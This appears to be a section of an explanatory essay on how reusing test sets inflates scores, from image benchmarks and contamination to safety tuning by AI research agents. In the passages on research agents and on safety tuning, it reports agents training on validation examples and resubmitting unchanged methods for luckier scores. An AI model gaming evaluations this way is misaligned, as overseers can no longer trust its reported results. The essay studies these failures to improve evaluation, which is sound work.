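Developers can get the detailed feedback they need to improve a system from the tuning set, where they may read every failure. The held-out set needs the fewest probes if our evaluator reveals only a yes-or-no answer to a question agreed in advance, which might be whether the assistant refuses at least 95% of fraud requests.

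The theorems behind this rule don't account for failures that are too serious to withhold. If a held-out probe shows that the assistant gives working instructions for a serious crime, the evaluator should tell the developer, even though her error bars may no longer hold. She should then draw a new held-out set before making another claim about the pass rate. She should also publish how many versions she has tested on each set and what she told the developer after each test, because nobody else can check the count without that record.

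## How much inflation has been measured

The bounds in the last two sections limit how much inflation reuse could cause. Researchers have also measured the actual inflation, mostly by testing the same systems on fresh data. After ordinary tuning, it has usually been under two percentage points. It has been far larger when people or AI agents pursued the score itself, or when a system's training data contained the test questions or rewritten versions of them.

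### Rebuilt test sets and competition scoreboards

By 2019, researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, a much larger public collection with 1,000 categories. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each by following the original procedures for collecting images. Existing classifiers scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

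The classifiers' rankings hardly changed on the new images, and improvements on the old images carried over. If years of tuning had caused the drops in score, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because they had benefited most from earlier results. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The stable rankings are good evidence that reuse had not distorted the order of the classifiers, but weaker evidence that the scores were not inflated. If tuning had raised every classifier's score by two points, the rankings would be the same, and nobody could separate those two points from the difficulty of the new images.

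Kaggle largely avoids this problem when it splits its test data into public and private parts at random, because both parts then come from the same population. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, the private score decides who wins a Kaggle competition, so participants have a good reason not to tune too closely to the public one, an incentive that a company lacks if it advertises the score it tuned on.

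### Choosing among 30 settings

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models in a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of a single round of tuning on the test set. Tuning means choosing hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how quickly a model adjusts its parameters. Textbooks forbid using the test set for this, but developers do it. The published code for the language model RoBERTa, for example, keeps the version with the highest accuracy on one set of examples and reports its accuracy on the same set.

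In each run, the researchers split the data again into training, validation and test sets, and trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings. They then compared the test accuracy of the model that did best on the validation set with that of the model that did best on the test set. The first model was chosen without using the test set, so its test accuracy is an unbiased estimate. If the validation and test sets are the same size, neither way of choosing finds better models on average, so the whole gap in test accuracy is inflation.

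They did 30 such runs for each of eight model designs on each of five tests. One test, MNIST-1D, is an artificial task of classifying short signals. The three language tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

| Test | Examples available | Average gap (points) | Range across the eight designs | Runs with no gap |
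|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.8 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 26% |
| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 1.1 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 1.3 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.6 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% |

The gap was largest on the smallest collection and smallest on the largest, as we would expect if it came from chance error. In the runs with no gap, the same model nearly always came first on both the validation and the test set, so choosing on the test set gained nothing. This remained true when the researchers tried 100 settings instead of 30 for one MNIST-1D design and used larger validation and test sets. In 16 of those 30 runs, the same model came first on both sets.

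Fregonara and colleagues report statistically significant overfitting for all 40 combinations of design and test. Their criterion is easy to meet, because a gap of any size in four of the 30 runs is enough for significance. The gap is also never negative, since the model with the best test accuracy can't score lower on the test set than the model chosen by validation. The gap sizes in the table are more informative.

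In 35 of the 40 combinations, the average gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of the validation choice's accuracy. For someone reading a single result, an unusual data split or random starting point is therefore a bigger concern than test-set tuning. Averaging many runs removes that noise but not the gap, which always makes the developer's result look better than it is.

When every design was tuned on the test set, the rankings stayed the same on three tests, and on each of the other two a single pair of neighbours swapped places. The rankings can change more if only some developers tune on the test set. On MRPC, when no design was tuned on the test set, the leading design scored 86.2% and RoBERTa came second with 86.0%. Tuning on the test set would have raised RoBERTa to 87.1% and first place, and would have moved the seventh-place design up to fifth. Fregonara and colleagues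 want researchers to report test-set tuning openly, which would at least let readers compare designs that were tuned the same way.

The researchers also trained models directly on the test data, and these scored nearly 99% or higher on every test. Choosing among 30 settings gave less than a tenth of the improvement that training on the test data did.

### Choosing a prompt on a small sample

A developer who chooses a system prompt often has far fewer examples than these researchers did. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) reports measurements of the inflation from choosing a prompt. Two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, sorted bank customers' messages by what the customer wanted. The prompt included some correctly sorted messages, chosen by a "recipe". Li and Long compared up to 64 recipes on the same validation messages, kept the best one and measured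 its error on other data. They repeated this selection on 12,000 resampled sets for each model.

For *M* recipes and *k* validation messages, the average inflation grew roughly in proportion to √(ln *M* / *k*), as the theory of choosing the best of several versions predicts. Li and Long prove that this average cannot exceed √(ln *M* / (2*k*)), which is 18 points for 64 recipes and 64 messages, and 4.6 points for 64 recipes and 1,000 messages. A wider limit, meant to hold for individual selections with high probability, held in all 24,000 cases and was conservative. The recipes were all reasonable ways to choose examples, and their scores probably tended to rise and fall together.

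### Research agents with and without access to the examples

An AI agent can try hundreds of versions of a model in the time a human researcher needs for a few. Bertran and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, from classifying census records to training a small language model. The agents received neutral instructions to try a range of approaches, and tried as many as several hundred per task. They saw only the validation score of each attempt. Accuracy on held-out data closely followed the validation score on all eight tasks.

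The researchers suspected that the successful strategies were too simple to contain much information about particular validation examples. To test this, they compressed each record-setting strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens and had a fresh agent rebuild the model from that prompt and the training data. For 38 of the 41 records, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation result or beat it. One strategy for training a language model made about 30 changes to the default settings, yet it still worked when compressed to 16 tokens. At eight tokens it lost essential details, such as the batch size, and performance fell sharply. Without a prompt, the fresh agent only matched the first attempt.

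In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far (the one-bit Ladder of the previous section). The models they found did at least as well on held-out data as those found with full scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

The overfitting at 38 of 102 checkpoints, mentioned in the first section, arose under very different conditions. Those agents had access to the validation examples and aggressive instructions to pursue the score. For several tasks, Bertran and colleagues also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels, which rewards memorisation. The agents often responded by training on the validation examples. Agents that received a 128-token summary of these strategies could not reproduce the results from any of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, but failed at only six of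 the other 64.

This contrast supports the idea that simple strategies protect against overfitting, but the experiment changed the access, the instructions and sometimes the data at once. It therefore doesn't show how an agent would behave with the same aggressive instructions but access only to scores, which is closer to the position of a developer who tunes against an evaluator's private probes.

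### Why ordinary tuning does so little damage

One explanation is that competing models are alike. Mania and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that models trained on the same benchmark often make very similar predictions. Testing a hundred similar models is therefore more like testing a handful of independent ones, so the best score is less likely to be due to luck.

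If 32 tokens are enough to describe a strategy to a capable agent, as the compression experiments suggest, the strategy can't contain many details about thousands of individual validation examples. Bertran and colleagues took this idea from Arora and Zhang (2021), who proposed measuring overfitting by the length of the description that an informed but unbiased expert would need to rebuild the model.

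The experiment by Fregonara and colleagues points to a third, which is that developers have few real choices. Some settings are so much better than others that they score highest on almost any sample. If only two or three of the 30 models have a realistic chance of scoring highest, the developer is effectively choosing among those few.

These explanations describe habits that developers and agents don't have to keep. Fregonara and colleagues, for instance, used random search, a weak form of adaptive reuse because it picks each setting without using earlier scores. They cite work by Makarova and colleagues (2021) showing that Bayesian optimisation, which does use earlier scores, can substantially overfit a validation set. Bertran and colleagues cite a large reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues (2025), who found that overfitting from hyperparameter tuning is common and usually mild, but that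 in some cases the chosen settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

The majority attack described in an earlier section violates the assumption of similar models. Its random lists of answers have nothing in common, so each score provides new information about the sample. An agent that trains on the validation examples violates the assumption of simple strategies. An agent that has learned to maximise whatever number it receives may find either method by itself, without malicious intent.

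Simplicity also protects against only one of the two kinds of overfitting described earlier, because a simple rule can still overfit the probe population. The fraud assistant did this when it learned to refuse almost anything written in a polite style, and that rule is short enough for a fresh agent to follow.

### The best of many private versions

Selective reporting can inflate a score even without a fixed set of probes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish the rating of whichever did best. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before the company released Llama 4.

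Visitors keep asking new questions, so a company cannot memorise the test, but it can still pick a version that rated well by chance. If 27 equally good versions had independent ratings, the highest would on average be about two standard errors above its true value. To check the role of chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

The site's organisers disputed several of the paper's figures and the size of the effect. They argued that a simulation of choosing the best version treated real differences in quality as luck, and that a company which submits fewer versions than its rivals is not being treated unfairly.

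The objection about quality is partly right. When versions differ, the winner is usually a better model as well as a lucky one, but its rating during the private test is still somewhat too high on average, as in the earlier example of 100 fraud assistants. Votes cast after the company chooses would reduce this error. If they made up three-quarters of the votes behind a published rating, only about a quarter of the inflation from luck would remain. The argument about fairness doesn't address the bias, since a rule that lets every company test 27 versions would let every company inflate its rating.

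### Test questions in the training data

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, deliberately created the worst case by training small, outdated language models on the published test questions of HELM Lite, a collection of ten tests. After training on nine of the tests, a model with 69 million parameters scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The best model on the public scoreboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 80.9%.

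On the tenth test, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the small model scored 0%, compared with 97.2% for the best model on the scoreboard. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the small model was probably not answering in the required form. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that few developers would cheat this way. Their result shows that a published test offers no protection against deliberate cheating, but it does not show how much an ordinary model's score is inflated.

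Researchers have measured inflation by writing new questions to match old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems in the style of the public test GSM8K. Some model families scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had seen those problems in training.

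*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) applied the same approach to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions and is closer to a safety test. The researchers wrote a new set of questions, which they called a "retro-holdout", and used statistical comparisons and human judges to check that it closely resembled the original. Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. Because 16 points is the largest of 20 gaps, part of it may be luck. Both studies' results also depend on the new questions being no harder than the old ones.

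A later experiment found a kind of inflation that would not be detected even with perfectly matched questions. In 2026, researchers searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test question in different words. Developers usually filter out repeated strings of words, which misses most semantic duplicates. The researchers examined 1% of the main training text and all of the later fine-tuning data, and used a language model to judge the closest matches. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. They also found 70% of the logic puzzles in another test, ZebraLogic, word for word in the data from one training stage.

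To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers used MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, because they had found no duplicates of it in Olmo 3's training data. They fine-tuned the model on rewritten versions of half of MuSR's 250 problems, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and accuracy on the other half rose just as much, by up to 22 points. Accuracy on True Detective, a different set of mystery puzzles, stayed between 28% and 30%.

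In a more realistic version, the researchers mixed 500 duplicates into a set of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and trained three models on it. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the unseen half of MuSR by 13 to 19 points. The duplicates added about 10 to 11 points beyond the improvement seen in models trained on 10,000 clean examples.

The model had fitted the probe population, so an evaluator who had kept half of these probes secret would have seen almost the same score on both halves and concluded that nothing was wrong. Retro-holdouts would not reveal the problem either, because they are designed to match the original questions as closely as possible.

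The effect varied between tests. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles left accuracy on unseen puzzles about the same or lowered it. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised accuracy on unseen exercises by 7 points and on a separate programming test by 12, which looks more like a real gain in skill. The experiments don't measure how much duplicates inflated Olmo 3's published scores, because the researchers added their duplicates in a short final stage of training, whereas natural duplicates are scattered through an enormous amount of other text.

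### Tuning safety behaviour

Most of these measurements concern accuracy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied the tuning of safety behaviour directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing a method, training the model for about half an hour and reading its scores.

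The researchers kept three kinds of test apart:

- The agents tuned against a **hill-climbing set** of three to five public benchmarks. They saw each method's scores but none of the test questions.
- A **held-out benchmark** measured the same misbehaviour in a different setting. The agents never learned its name or its scores. The researchers used it to choose one of the leading methods for further testing.
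- In an **open-ended audit** called Petri, another AI model invented new scenarios and conversed with the tuned model for up to five turns. Nobody used the results to choose among these methods.

Chen and colleagues picked a method by its score on the held-out benchmark, so that benchmark served as a validation set for the chosen method. They acknowledge this and treat the audit as the real test.

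For each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, the method with the highest hill-climbing score also beat the untuned model on the held-out benchmark. In almost every comparison, the audit found less misbehaviour in the tuned models than in the untuned one. Methods with higher hill-climbing scores also tended to do better in the audit, so the agents had learned more than the quirks of their benchmarks.

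The tests did not always agree, however. When the agents tuned against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. In another trial, the researchers required the agents to propose unusual methods, which matched or beat the ordinary ones on the hill-climbing benchmarks. In the audit, the unusual method was much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing flattery, a difference that the hill-climbing scores did not show.

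These disagreements don't measure inflation, because the benchmarks and the audit differ in their questions, scoring rules and difficulty, so a smaller improvement on one may have several causes. To isolate probe overfitting, the researchers would also have needed fresh questions from the hill-climbing benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues warn that the best hill-climbing score is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 scores. Their benchmarks had about 200 examples on average. If 150 methods each had a true pass rate of 50% on a 200-example benchmark, and their scores were independent, the best score would be about nine points too high on average. The real bias was probably much smaller, because the agents tried similar methods and had to do well on several benchmarks at once. The bias still complicates the paper's comparison of the agents' best methods with the ideas of 28 experienced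 human researchers, who could not revise their proposals after seeing a score.

The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in ten, agents had built training data to imitate a benchmark's format. Only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its scoreboard. Monitoring can catch this behaviour when agents write down their reasoning, but a human developer who reruns a disappointing test may leave no such record.

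The agents also had to preserve the models' general abilities, but the check caught only large drops. It rejected a method only if the 95% interval for its score lay entirely below the untuned model's interval, which takes a drop of about 11 to 13 points at these sample sizes. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed.

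In a separate trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions against the Petri audit. The best one reached a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is biased upward because the agent tuned against Petri and this was the highest score it found.

### What remains unmeasured for safety probes

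None of these studies tuned an AI assistant on a random sample of safety probes, recorded every version, and tested the final version on both fresh probes from the same population and real requests. Such an experiment would separate the two kinds of overfitting for safety behaviour. Fregonara and colleagues measured probe overfitting cleanly, but for accuracy on public datasets. Chen and colleagues tested whether safety improvements carry over to new settings, but not how much luck had raised the original scores.

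The accuracy results may also be a poor guide to very reliable systems, for which the failure rate matters more than the pass rate. Suppose 30 versions of the fraud assistant each truly fail 0.5% of requests, and a developer tests them all on the same 1,000 probes. Each version should fail about five. If their results were independent, the best-scoring version would fail only about one on average. Its pass rate would be too high by just 0.4 points, less than most of the gaps in the table above, but its reported failure rate would be about a fifth of the true one. The error would be smaller if the versions tended to fail the same probes, but nobody knows how much the failures of successive versions of a safety-tuned assistant overlap.

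Outsiders cannot work out the inflation in a particular company's safety score from published averages. They would need the record of versions and feedback recommended in the previous section, and they would also need to know whether the training data contained probes or their semantic duplicates. Researchers could search Olmo 3's training data only because its developers had published it, and the developers of most leading models do not publish theirs.
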